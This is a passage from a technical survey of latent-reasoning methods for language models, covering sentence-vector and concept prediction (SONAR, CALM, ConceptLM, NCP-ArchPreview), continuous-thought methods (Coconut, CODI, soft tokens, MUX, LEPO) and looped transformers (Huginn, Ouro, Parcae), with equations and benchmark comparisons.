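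*SONAR-LLM* (2025) keeps the sentence vectors but trains on the probability of the actual tokens. Training then penalizes a predicted vector that lies between those of two sentences only if the decoder gives the real sentence a low probability. The paper says that the method adds no fundamentally new abilities compared with existing language models.

### How conceptual is a SONAR vector?

SONAR does well on translations because it was trained to, and *SONAR* (2023) tested it extensively on finding similar sentences. It is much more sensitive to a sentence's wording than to its language. On web text, the original decoder reconstructed sentences with a BLEU score of 75.7, and a retrained decoder reached 87.5. The decoders could score that high only if the vector stored most of the exact words along with the meaning.

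Barrault and colleagues also added noise to 50 million SONAR vectors and decoded the results. BLEU fell faster than a measure of similarity in meaning, which suggests that the gist survives small errors better than the phrasing does. However, for some "fragile" vectors, a small shift drastically changed the decoded meaning. The most fragile 5% typically came from links, references, identifiers, numbers and text that mixes languages. This is a serious weakness for reasoning, because a calculation will go wrong if 42 turns into 47 between steps.

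There is less evidence on whether sentence vectors can be combined meaningfully. The failure of the squared-error model shows that the midpoint between two sentences need not be a sensible sentence, but averaging is only one way to combine vectors. SONAR also encodes each sentence separately, so the vector for "He drove to the bank" cannot reflect a fishing pole mentioned in an earlier sentence. The LCM has to infer which kind of bank is meant from the neighbouring vectors, and a French decoder then has to choose between the words for a riverbank and a financial bank.

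### One vector for four tokens

In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) chose a smaller unit for a more practical purpose, to generate text in fewer steps. In their design, CALM, a small network compresses each group of four tokens into a vector, and a transformer predicts the next vector.

Ten numbers are enough to recover the four tokens with over 99.9% accuracy. But this code is so tightly packed that a slight error can make it decode to unrelated text, and a language model could not learn to predict it. Shao and colleagues therefore used 128 numbers, added noise to them and hid 15% of the input tokens during training. The resulting code spreads its information across the numbers, and the decoder still recovers over 99.9% of tokens under substantial noise.

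CALM deals with averaging through its training loss. For each position, the model draws eight samples, and training compares them with 100 noisy versions of the true vector and with each other:

L = 2 E‖ẑ − z‖ − E‖ẑ − ẑ′‖

Here ẑ and ẑ′ are any two separate samples, z is one of the noisy versions, and E stands for the average. In the earlier example with two sentences at 0 and 4, ignoring the noise, a model that always outputs 2 is 2 away from the truth and its samples never differ, so its loss is 4. A model that outputs 0 and 4 equally often is also 2 away from the truth on average, but its samples are 2 apart on average, so its loss is only 2. The second term rewards the model for producing the right amount of variety. Unlike diffusion, this approach generates each vector in one step.

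CALM produces samples but not probabilities, so it can't be scored with perplexity, the usual measure for language models. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Shao and colleagues instead devised BrierLM, which draws two samples from the model, adds a point for each one that matches the real text, and subtracts a point if the samples match each other. It combines the results for strings of one to four tokens into a score of up to 100. For ordinary transformers, this score tracks the standard loss closely, with a correlation of −0.97.

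| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²⁰ operations) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 281M | 6.6 | 6.05 |
| CALM | 371M | 3.7 | 5.72 |
| Transformer | 849M | 22.5 | 8.98 |
| CALM | 1.82B | 19.5 | 8.53 |

The largest CALM uses 37% less compute per generated token than the 849-million-parameter transformer, though its score is a little lower. The reduction comes from taking fewer steps, not from continuous prediction itself. When Shao and colleagues gave every token its own vector, CALM used more compute than an ordinary transformer and performed worse. These scores measure how well the models predict Wikipedia articles, so they are weak evidence of how well the models reason.

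Shao and colleagues first tried feeding each predicted vector straight back into the transformer, but performance dropped noticeably because the model had difficulty extracting information from the vector. CALM therefore decodes each vector into four tokens and uses those tokens as input to predict the next vector.

There is little reason to call a CALM vector a concept. It has to reproduce exact tokens, so paraphrases need different vectors, and the network that creates it receives only four tokens, without the surrounding text. The four-token groups also don't follow grammatical boundaries. If each word is one token, "Fred drove to the bank" splits after "the". Adding "Yesterday" at the start changes the groups to "Yesterday Fred drove to" and "the bank", so the same clause gets different vectors.

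### Predicting a concept as a hint for the next tokens

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes ConceptLM, which still generates one token at a time. It also roughly predicts the next four tokens, and this prediction guides the choice of each one.

The model averages the hidden states of every four tokens into one vector, c. It divides c into segments and learns a codebook of 64 entries for each. Two extra transformer layers read the earlier averages and assign weights to the entries in every codebook. The weighted sums, joined together, form the predicted concept ĉ. The model adds ĉ to the hidden states of the tokens it is meant to guide, and the remaining layers predict those tokens as usual. The training objective has three terms:

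L = L_token + L_concept + L_codebook

L_token is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. L_concept is the average of ‖ĉ − c‖², and L_codebook moves the codebook entries towards the averages they represent.

Although the paper describes the concepts as discrete, the model never selects a single one. If two entries are equally likely, ĉ contains their midpoint, like the prediction of the squared-error LCM. This is less harmful here because ĉ only guides token prediction, and the sampler still chooses real tokens.

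Liu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 design on 8 billion tokens. At 1.5 billion parameters, the plain model had a perplexity of 14.99 on web text, a version with two more ordinary layers had 14.94, and ConceptLM had 14.40. Their average accuracy on nine tasks, mostly commonsense questions and reading, was 43.9%, 43.5% and 45.1%, respectively. ContextLM, an earlier design that also works on groups of tokens but has no codebook, reached 14.60 and 45.0%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on having a vocabulary of concepts.

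Other results also show differences so small that they could easily be noise. In a model with 160 million parameters, the extra layers alone gave 39.6% accuracy, adding the concept loss gave 39.5%, and adding both the concept and codebook losses gave 40.3%. When Liu and colleagues added the method to Llama-3.1-8B and continued training, the average on four benchmarks was 47.6%, against 47.5% for the same training without it.

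### NCP-ArchPreview: the same idea at scale

A much larger test came in September 2026. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes a model with 8.9 billion parameters trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. It is based on OLMo-3-7B, an open American model, and inserts eight concept layers between two stacks of 16 ordinary layers. The objective is ConceptLM's, with adjustable weights:

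L = L_token + α L_concept + β L_codebook

The team compared it with the released OLMo-3-7B after the main training stage and again after a shorter second stage. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 contains competition problems.

| Test | OLMo-3, stage 1 | NCP, stage 1 | OLMo-3, stage 2 | NCP, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 46.6 | 49.0 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K | 39.3 | 45.3 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
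| MATH-500 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 43.4 | 43.9 |
| HumanEval | 27.1 | 31.4 | 49.3 | 45.6 |

The improvement on GSM8K is the best evidence that any of these designs helps with reasoning. It shrinks after the second stage but doesn't disappear, while the lead on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, becomes a deficit.

However, the new model is also bigger. In shorter runs of 200 billion tokens, its training loss was clearly lower than that of an ordinary model with equal compute. It approached but did not match the loss of an ordinary model with equal parameters, which used about 18% more compute. This is a gain in efficiency, but the equal-sized model did not go through the full training, so we don't know how it would have scored on GSM8K.

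The design also adds connections that let layers use the outputs of many earlier layers. In a version with about 1 billion parameters, these connections alone lowered the loss by 0.032. In a comparison of two 3-billion-parameter models that both had the connections, the concept layers and concept loss together lowered the loss by only 0.010, even though the concept model had 19 layers and the other had 16. The two figures can't simply be added because they come from different model sizes, but the connections may account for more of the improvement than the concepts do.

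The concept predictions influence the model's answers. When the team trained only the codebooks and the parts that predict their entries (17 million parameters) on mathematics problems, GSM8K accuracy rose from 46.8% to 52.7%. LoRA, a standard method that adds a small set of trainable parameters, reached 53.1% with the same number.

### Concepts or groups of words?

Codes can be useful without being conceptual, as the GPT-2 version of ConceptLM shows most clearly. Its concept layers come before the first ordinary layer, so each "concept" is the average of four token embeddings. An average ignores order, so "Fred saw the bear" and "the bear saw Fred" have the same code if each word is one token and capital letters don't matter. The code therefore fails the test of meaningful combination. Yet this version had a lower perplexity (14.40) than one with the concept layers after the first ordinary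 layer (14.51).

The codebooks also put no pressure on the model to merge paraphrases, because every four-token string could have its own code. Twelve codebooks of 64 entries allow about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token strings. NCP-ArchPreview has 32 codebooks of 128 entries, or 224 bits per concept, while four tokens from a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's need only 68 bits.

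NCP-ArchPreview has a better claim to predicting concepts than its predecessor, because it averages hidden states after 16 layers, when they probably contain a good deal of meaning from context. But it still cuts the text after every fourth token, so the "Yesterday" problem remains. Liu and colleagues found that ConceptLM uses nearly all its codebook entries, but this doesn't show that the entries represent concepts. A direct test would compare the model's codes for paraphrases and translations with its codes for unrelated sentences. Until someone does this, "compressed word groups" is the safer description of the units in CALM, ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview. SONAR's vectors come closest to concepts, but the measured gain in mathematics came from a model that doesn't use them.

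## Feeding hidden vectors back as thoughts

The concept models in the previous section changed the units a model predicts. A more direct proposal keeps the units but feeds the model's hidden state back in as the next input instead of reducing it to one word. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues call this method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Most later methods build on it or try to fix its problems.

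### Coconut, step by step

One of their arithmetic problems is about John, who cuts his grass to 2 inches. It grows half an inch a month, he cuts it again at 4 inches, and each cut costs $100. How much does he pay a year? The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. A trained Coconut model instead does the following:

1. It reads the question as ordinary tokens, followed by a special token that marks the start of latent reasoning.
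2. It takes the last layer's hidden state at that marker and uses it as the input at the next position, skipping the output layer, the sampler and the embedding table.
3. It runs through all its layers again, with the earlier positions still in the cache, and feeds back the new hidden state. It repeats this until it has used a fixed number of vectors, which is six for arithmetic.
4. It reads a second special token, which marks the end of latent reasoning, and writes "300" in ordinary tokens.

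Hao and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when to stop, but it worked about as well as a fixed number of thoughts, so they kept the fixed number because it was simpler.

Training is harder because there are no examples of correct continuous thoughts for the model to imitate. Coconut therefore starts with written solutions and gradually replaces their steps with vectors. In the first stage, the model learns to write all four steps. In the next, two vectors replace the first step, "4 − 2 = 2", and the model writes the other three. Then four vectors replace the first two steps, and six replace the first three. The final stage keeps the six vectors and removes any remaining text before the answer.

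The training loss covers only the remaining text, so a vector is useful if it makes later steps easier to predict, even if it doesn't encode the step it replaced. The error signal can pass back through the vectors because they are continuous. But the model has to compute them one after another, each in a separate pass, which makes training hard to parallelize.

Hao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The token counts below leave out pause tokens.

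| GPT-2 trained to | GSM8K | Tokens | ProsQA | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write out its reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Answer at once | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Use Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Use Coconut, without the stages | 14.4% | 8.2 | 76.1% | 14.2 |
| Use pause tokens, with the stages | 24.1% | 2.2 | 96.6% | 8.2 |

ProsQA is a puzzle made of invented facts, such as "every terpus is a brimpus", which form a graph of about 23 nodes and 36 links. The model has to find a path through the graph to decide, for instance, whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. When GPT-2 writes out its reasoning, it often follows a wrong branch and then invents a link to get out of it. Hao and colleagues argue that a model reasoning with vectors avoids this by keeping several branches open, as in breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time.

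On ProsQA, the pause tokens in the last row score within half a point of Coconut, even though a pause token is the same fixed symbol every time and carries nothing forward from the previous step. The staged training therefore probably explains nearly all of the gain on ProsQA. On arithmetic, the vectors beat pause tokens by ten points, which is better evidence that feeding them back helps. A later section covers more direct tests of whether models use the vectors.

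The benefit also shrank on larger models. Compared with answering immediately, Coconut raised GSM8K accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% with Llama 3.2-3B, but only from 42.2% to 43.6% with Llama 3-8B. Hao and colleagues suggest that long training on language makes the switch to vectors harder.

### CODI: match the state just before the answer

In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) blame the staged training, since anything the model forgets at one stage hurts its training at the next. They instead train one model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, the model reads the question and the correct written steps, then answers. As the student, it reads only the question, produces six vectors much as Coconut does, then answers.

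Both versions reach the answer through the words "The answer is:". At the colon, the teacher's hidden state has already drawn on the written steps through attention. Training pulls the student's state at the colon towards the teacher's, at every layer:

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ · mean over layers of |h_teacher − h_student|

The first two terms are ordinary prediction losses. The third treats the teacher's state as fixed and adjusts only the student's. Without this third term, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%.

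The teacher's written reasoning has to omit the last step. If "100 × 3 = 300" stays in, the teacher can copy 300 straight to the answer, and its state at the colon contains little of the earlier reasoning. Accuracy fell to 31.7% when that step was left in.

CODI's 43.7% nearly matches the 44.1% that GPT-2 reached with written reasoning. It uses eight positions (six vectors and two markers) instead of about 25 tokens, and the time per problem fell from 0.17 to 0.06 seconds. Llama-3.2-1B was better at written reasoning, and with that model CODI trailed by 55.6% to 61.6%. In these comparisons, the models had trained on solutions written as bare equations. When Shen and colleagues trained on solutions in full English sentences, CODI slightly beat written reasoning on GPT-2 (35.3% to 34.8%) but still trailed on Llama (49.7% to 54.1%).

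### Soft tokens: an average of words

Soft tokens are a gentler change. The model computes its probabilities for the next token as usual but doesn't pick one. It feeds itself the average of all the word embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, which Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, write as

ẽ = Σ p(v) E(v)

where E(v) is the input embedding of word v. In the example from the first section, the model gave "of" 67%, "to" 9% and "and" 24%. Suppose their input embeddings are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). The soft token is then

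0.67 × (4, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 4) + 0.24 × (2, 2) = (3.16, 0.84)

This is still close to the embedding of "of" but shifts towards the other two.

Some information is still lost. If "of" and "to" were equally likely, their average would be (2, 2), which is also the embedding of "and". Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, so an exact match like this is unlikely. But vocabularies are larger still, so different sets of probabilities can produce the same average.

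A model can use soft tokens without being trained to, but they don't reliably help. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (Liu, Min and Cheng, 2026) compared them with written reasoning on four sets of school mathematics problems. With Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy was 44.5% for soft tokens and 50.5% for written reasoning. With Llama-3.1-8B, soft tokens did better, averaging 66.0% against 61.7%.

### Why hidden states make poor inputs

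A model's first layer learns to process rows of the embedding table, while training shapes the last hidden state to suit the output layer. Smaller models often use the same table for input embeddings and the output layer, so a hidden state that predicts "of" may resemble the input embedding of "of". Llama-3.1-8B has two separate tables, so a hidden state fed back into it may be unlike anything the first layer has processed.

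The results of Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. With Llama-3.2-3B, which uses the same table for input and output, Coconut averaged 50.3%, almost the same as written reasoning. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 41.5%, twenty points below written reasoning. CALM, from the previous section, also got worse when its vectors went straight back in as input.

Their repair is to mix the hidden state h with the soft token:

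e = α h + (1 − α) ẽ

In the three-word example, every possible soft token lies on the line between (4, 0) and (0, 4), where the two coordinates add up to 4. The hidden state was (1.5, 0.5), whose coordinates add up to 2, so it is off that line. Mixing it equally with the soft token gives (2.33, 0.67), whose coordinates add up to 3. The mixture is therefore half as far from the line and still keeps part of the hidden state. A smaller α brings the mixture closer to the line but keeps less of the context.

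Training inserts vectors only where the model was unsure of the next written token, so the model still writes out its solution, with vectors at the difficult places. This method averaged 68.8% with Llama-3.1-8B, and 70.3% with a small added network that helps connect the two spaces. Removing the mixing step lowered the score by 23.5 points on the 8-billion-parameter model but by only 8.0 on the 3-billion-parameter one, as we would expect if the mismatch explanation is right.

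However, the written-reasoning model in this comparison was weak, scoring 49.5% on GSM8K after training on the original problems. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.7% with written reasoning after training on an expanded set of about 385,000 examples. Latent Thoughts Tuning reached 58.5% on the same test, so it might not keep its lead over written reasoning with better training data.

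Kumar and colleagues try to stay near the embeddings in another way. A small added layer, g, predicts the step from one token's embedding to the next, and the model adds this step to its previous input:

eᵢ = eᵢ₋₁ + g(hᵢ₋₁)

After a fixed number of such moves, the model goes back to writing. The cosine distance between the final vectors and the embeddings of the matching written tokens was about 0.98, where 1 means unrelated directions. The method shortens answers, as described below, but probably not because its vectors stay close to words.

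### MUX: a vector that stands for a whole step

MUX trains each vector to represent all the tokens of one written step as a weighted mixture, whereas Coconut and CODI don't specify what an individual vector should contain.

For the step "6 − 4 = 2", equal weights would give each of the five symbols 20%. But "6 − 2 = 4" would then have exactly the same target. MUX therefore makes each weight 0.9 times the one before:

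| Step | 6 | − | 4 | = | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 − 4 = 2 | 24% | 22% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| 6 − 2 = 4 | 24% | 22% | 16% | 18% | 20% |

During training, each vector goes through the output layer, and the loss measures how far the resulting probabilities are from the target. MUX also keeps a version of CODI's matching term. When the model solves a problem, it feeds back the raw hidden state as Coconut does, so MUX improves what the vectors are trained to hold but doesn't fix the input mismatch. With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, GSM8K accuracy was 57.2% with the unequal weights and only slightly lower, 54.2%, with equal weights, perhaps because the order of symbols in an equation is often easy to guess.

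GPT-2 scored 48.1% with MUX and 44.1% with written reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.1% with MUX, 61.1% with CODI and 71.7% with written reasoning. But MUX beat written reasoning on the three other arithmetic sets, including SVAMP, a set of simple word problems (80.1% to 73.1%), though these results come from single training runs.

Suleymanzade and colleagues also tested a search puzzle in which the model puts a plus or minus before each number in a list to get the smallest non-negative total. MUX scored 99.6%, Coconut 92.8% and written reasoning 84.6%. A mixture suits this puzzle because one vector can hold all the running totals reachable so far, while a written chain that follows one choice at a time has to choose signs early.

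### Reinforcement learning on vectors

Reinforcement learning improves written reasoning by comparing different attempts at the same problem. The sampler provides this variety in text, but Coconut, CODI and plain soft tokens produce the same thoughts every time for a given question. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LEPO*, add random noise ε to the probabilities before averaging the embeddings:

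zₖ = exp((log pₖ + εₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + εⱼ)/τ)

When the temperature τ is 1, this multiplies each probability by a random factor and rescales the results to sum to one. If the factors for "of", "to" and "and" are 1, 3 and 2, the original 67%, 9% and 24% become 47%, 19% and 34%. The factors are drawn again for each attempt, so the next soft token is different. A lower temperature brings the mixture closer to a single word.

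The model makes several attempts at each problem, thinking first in soft tokens and then writing an answer. Training moves its probabilities towards the mixtures from successful attempts and away from those from failed ones.

With Qwen2.5-7B, LEPO averaged 45.3% on six mathematics tests, while GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning on written tokens, averaged 43.5%. LEPO scored higher on all six. On AIME 2025, a contest with 30 difficult problems, LEPO scored 8.3% and GRPO 5.1%, a difference of about one problem. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions where guessing among the four options would score 25%, LEPO scored 30.0% and GRPO 28.3%.

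### Codes that are not words

Another way to keep sampling is to reason in discrete tokens that have no meaning in any human language. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) add 64 reserved tokens to a model's vocabulary. With their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the model writes up to 128 of these before its answer.

The new reserved tokens start with random embeddings, so the model has to learn to use them. It first trains on sequences that contain the question, a written solution, a run of reserved tokens and the answer. A mask lets the reserved tokens attend to the written solution but prevents the answer from doing so. Anything useful in the solution must therefore reach the answer through the reserved tokens' hidden states. The model then trains to produce reserved tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of both stages, reinforcement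 learning refines the reserved-token sequences, with another language model grading the answers.

The results below show only a small loss of accuracy, although the bandwidth argument from the first section implies a large one, since choosing one of 64 tokens conveys at most 6 bits. Attention to the cached hidden states may supply the missing information.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Discrete Latent Reasoning, which makes discrete codes from written solutions. The method turns each solution into an image of its text, compresses the image with a network built for reading documents, and quantises the resulting vectors with a codebook of 10,000 entries. A language model learns to predict these codes like any other token. A separate decoder turns the codes back into rough text, and during reinforcement learning the model gets an extra reward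 if a frozen copy of the model can solve the problem from that text.

### What shorter reasoning costs

The following results come from the larger models and harder tests, with average token counts in brackets. The counts for Discrete Latent Reasoning cover only the reasoning, while those for Abstract Chain-of-Thought also include the answer.

| Method | Model | Test | Written reasoning | Codes |
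|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete Latent Reasoning | Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 83.1% (120) | 62.2% (6.5) |
| Discrete Latent Reasoning | Qwen3-VL-8B | MATH-500 | 69.4% (311) | 54.0% (30) |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.6% (1,671) | 90.8% (144) |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 51.5% (1,382) | 50.5% (174) |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 25.6% (9,343) | 24.4% (3,438) |

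Discrete Latent Reasoning is the clearest case of trading accuracy for shorter reasoning, and how much accuracy it loses depends on the difficulty of the problem. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 97.8% on MultiArith, a set of easy word problems, compared with 98.5% for written reasoning. On GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into GSM8K problems, it scored 19.3%, compared with 52.3% for written reasoning. The comparison favours the codes, because they were trained with reinforcement learning and the written-reasoning models were not. Before reinforcement learning, the codes scored only 39.8% on MATH-500 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

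Abstract Chain-of-Thought looks much better, with answers less than a tenth as long and a loss of 1.8 points on MATH-500. But a simpler method that gradually deletes the written steps, without adding reserved tokens, reached 88.6% with 169 tokens, so much of the saving doesn't depend on them. The AIME result needs more caution because the model can write at most 128 reserved tokens, so about 3,300 of its 3,438 tokens must be ordinary text. It probably still does much of its reasoning in words, after the reserved tokens. Ramji and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's own thinking mode in all these tests, so the scores for written reasoning are not the best the model can do.

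Whether Kumar and colleagues' method beats written reasoning depends on how many steps the model is allowed. They limited Qwen3-1.7B to 512 steps on MATH-500, counting both vectors and words. Written reasoning solved almost nothing because it ran out of steps, while ten latent moves followed by text solved over 40% of the problems. The median correct answer took about 350 steps instead of 2,000, and the median time per problem fell from 45.7 to 8.6 seconds. With a limit of 4,096 steps, written reasoning caught up and often did better. Using 80 or 100 latent moves lowered accuracy, probably because small errors build up without written tokens to interrupt them.

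Comparisons between papers are unreliable, since the same method can give very different results in each. CODI scored 61.1% on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B in the MUX comparison, but Chang and colleagues list it at 7.3% with Qwen3-4B, far below the 27.4% that model got by answering immediately. They took the 7.3% figure from earlier work, and a poorly tuned run seems a more likely explanation than a real difference between the models.

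The main results in these papers come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. The largest model tested was Qwen3-32B, which Ramji and colleagues used in a supplementary test. The hardest benchmarks were AIME and GPQA-Diamond. On those two, only LEPO, whose thoughts are averages of ordinary words, clearly beat its written counterpart.

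## Running the same layers several times

Coconut passes the top layer's hidden state to the next position. A looped transformer sends it back to an earlier layer at the same position, so the model processes each token several times before predicting the next one. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way, but the measurements come from much smaller open models.

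Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, define the design as

F⁽ᵗ⁾ = output layer ∘ M ∘ … ∘ M ∘ embedding, with M applied t times

M is the whole stack of layers, and each function takes the result of the one to its right. With t = 1, this is an ordinary transformer. Their model Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and runs them four times, so its effective depth is 48 × 4 = 192 layers. Other models loop only part of the stack. For these, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use the formula

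effective depth = fixed layers + loops × looped layers

Looping partly addresses the wiring problem from the first section. In the story about Fred, the state at "bank" comes to represent a riverbank only in the deep layers. On the second loop, that state enters the first layer, so the shallow layers at later words can access it through attention. But the first loop for each new token still starts from the token's embedding, not from the final state at the previous position.

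A looped model is also easier to train than Coconut, because each loop can process all positions in a training text in parallel, and the text doesn't have to include worked solutions.

### The Universal Transformer

In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) replaced the transformer's stack of layers with a single layer applied repeatedly. On bAbI, a set of questions about very short stories, this cut the error rate from 15.2% to 0.2% when they trained a separate model for each type of question. They also trained models on strings of 40 digits and tested them on strings of 400. The Universal Transformer copied 91% of digits correctly, compared with 53% for the ordinary transformer. However, the Universal Transformer got only 2% of long additions entirely right.

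The model can also learn how many steps to run for each word. At every step, it computes a halting probability for each position and stops updating that position once the running total passes a threshold. It averaged 2.3 steps per position on bAbI questions that depend on one fact, 3.1 on those that depend on two and 3.8 on those that depend on three.

This kind of halting has not generalised well. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested it on graphs, where the model had to tell whether one node can be reached from another. The learned number of steps barely grew with the distance between the nodes, and accuracy fell to chance when the nodes were eight or more links apart. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) reports that many later designs dropped or replaced learned halting.

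### Huginn: a variable number of loops

Huginn, from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, has 3.5 billion parameters and loops only its middle layers:

e = P(x), sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), output = C(sᵣ)

The model's first two layers turn the text into vectors. The next four layers run repeatedly, each time updating a state that starts as random noise. The last two layers turn the final state into a prediction. With 32 loops, the model is effectively 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers deep. The repeated layers receive the text vectors on every loop, because otherwise the text could influence the result only through the starting state.

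During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random, averaging about 32 but occasionally going much higher. After training, the user can set the number or let the model stop when its next-word probabilities barely change between loops. With this stopping rule, Huginn used an average of 3.5 more loops on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Huginn can also start each new token from the previous token's final state, which combines looping with a connection between positions much like Coconut's. This saved one or two loops per token without extra training.

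The finished Huginn model solved none of the GSM8K problems with one loop and 34.8% with 32 loops. Easier tasks needed fewer loops. HellaSwag scores, for example, were close to their peak after eight. However, Huginn also wrote out its steps on GSM8K. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) suppressed the written steps and found that extra loops could not make up for their loss.

### Keeping the loop stable

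Huginn's first two training runs failed. In the first, repeated mixing made the hidden states at all positions nearly identical, so the model made the same prediction at every position. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 loops gave the same result as one. Geiping and colleagues fixed these problems by rescaling the vectors before and after each part of a layer and by lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

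Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, explain a different failure, in which the state grows without limit. They split each loop into a simple linear part and everything else:

hₜ₊₁ = A hₜ + B e + (attention and feed-forward terms)

Suppose h is a single number that starts at 0, B e is 1, and the last term is zero. If A is 0.5, h goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and settles at 2. If A is 1.2, h goes through 1, 2.2 and 3.64 and reaches about 1,700 after 32 loops. In a real model, A is a matrix, and the runs that failed were those where its largest stretching factor reached 1 or more.

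Parcae uses one factor per coordinate and computes each as e⁻ᶜ with c always positive, so every factor stays between 0 and 1. This guarantees stability only for the linear part, but in practice Parcae trained successfully at five times the highest learning rate that worked for the unprotected loop.

### Ouro: learning when to stop

Zhu and colleagues, many of them at ByteDance, trained the Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens, with loops from the start. They began with eight loops, but the training loss spiked, so they switched to four. The smaller model, Ouro-1.4B, has 24 layers. They made the larger model partway through training by duplicating those layers.

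After each loop, a small "exit gate" estimates the probability λ that the model stops there, if it hasn't stopped already. Suppose λ is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 for the first three loops. The model then has a 0.2 chance of stopping after the first loop, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 after the second, and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 after the third. The fourth loop gets the remaining 0.16.

| Loop | λ | Probability of stopping here | Total so far |
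|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 4 | – | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The model stops at the first loop where the total reaches a threshold set by the user. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 stops it after two loops and 0.8 after three.

Training makes a prediction after every loop and weights each prediction's loss ℓₜ by the probability pₜ of stopping there:

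L = Σ pₜ ℓₜ − β H(p)

H is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, so the second term rewards spreading them across the loops. Without it, the gate would shift probability towards the last loop, which usually predicts best. That loop would then get more of the training signal and improve, until the gate never stopped early. In a later stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only while another loop noticeably reduced the loss. On MMLU, Ouro-1.4B then reached about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67.4% with all four.

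These savings are hard to get in practice. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, doesn't support stopping at a different loop for each token, which also hindered reinforcement learning on Ouro. Each loop also produces its own keys and values, so four loops need four times the cache. While generating text, Ouro can keep only the last loop's cache with little loss in accuracy. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 78.9%, and MATH-500 fell from 82.4% to 80.4%. Keeping only the first loop's cache cut GSM8K accuracy to 18.7%.

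### Equal parameters or equal compute?

Ouro does very well for its size. This table compares it with Qwen3 models before their final chat training:

| Test | Ouro-1.4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| MATH-500 | 82.4 | 25.8 | 59.6 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 66.5 | 77.4 |

With four loops, Ouro-1.4B uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with more than 5 billion parameters, so it saves memory but not computation. The training data also differed, and Ouro's last stage included many worked solutions, which probably explains part of the large gap on MATH-500. Among versions trained to write long chains of thought, Ouro-2.6B scored 50.3% on AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B scored 51.3% and Qwen3-8B scored 66.7%.

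Prairie and colleagues compared Parcae, a looped model, with an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. At 1.3 billion parameters, Parcae averaged 28.4 on a broad set of tasks, compared with 25.5 for the transformer. A Parcae model with 770 million parameters almost matched the larger transformer, at 25.1. This is good evidence that loops help a model of fixed size, but Parcae ran the middle third of its layers eight times, which takes about three times as much computation per token.

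Not looping saves compute, so a comparison at equal compute depends on how the ordinary model's savings are used. One option is to train it on more text. Prairie and colleagues found that, in this case, the looped model does worse at small budgets and better at larger ones. With 370 million parameters, the looped model scored 15.2 and the ordinary model 16.8 at the smallest budget tested for that size. At the largest budget, four times as big, the looped model scored 20.1 and the ordinary model 18.1. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) also found that two loops can beat extra text for small models already trained on a great deal of it, while four loops gave a weaker return on compute.

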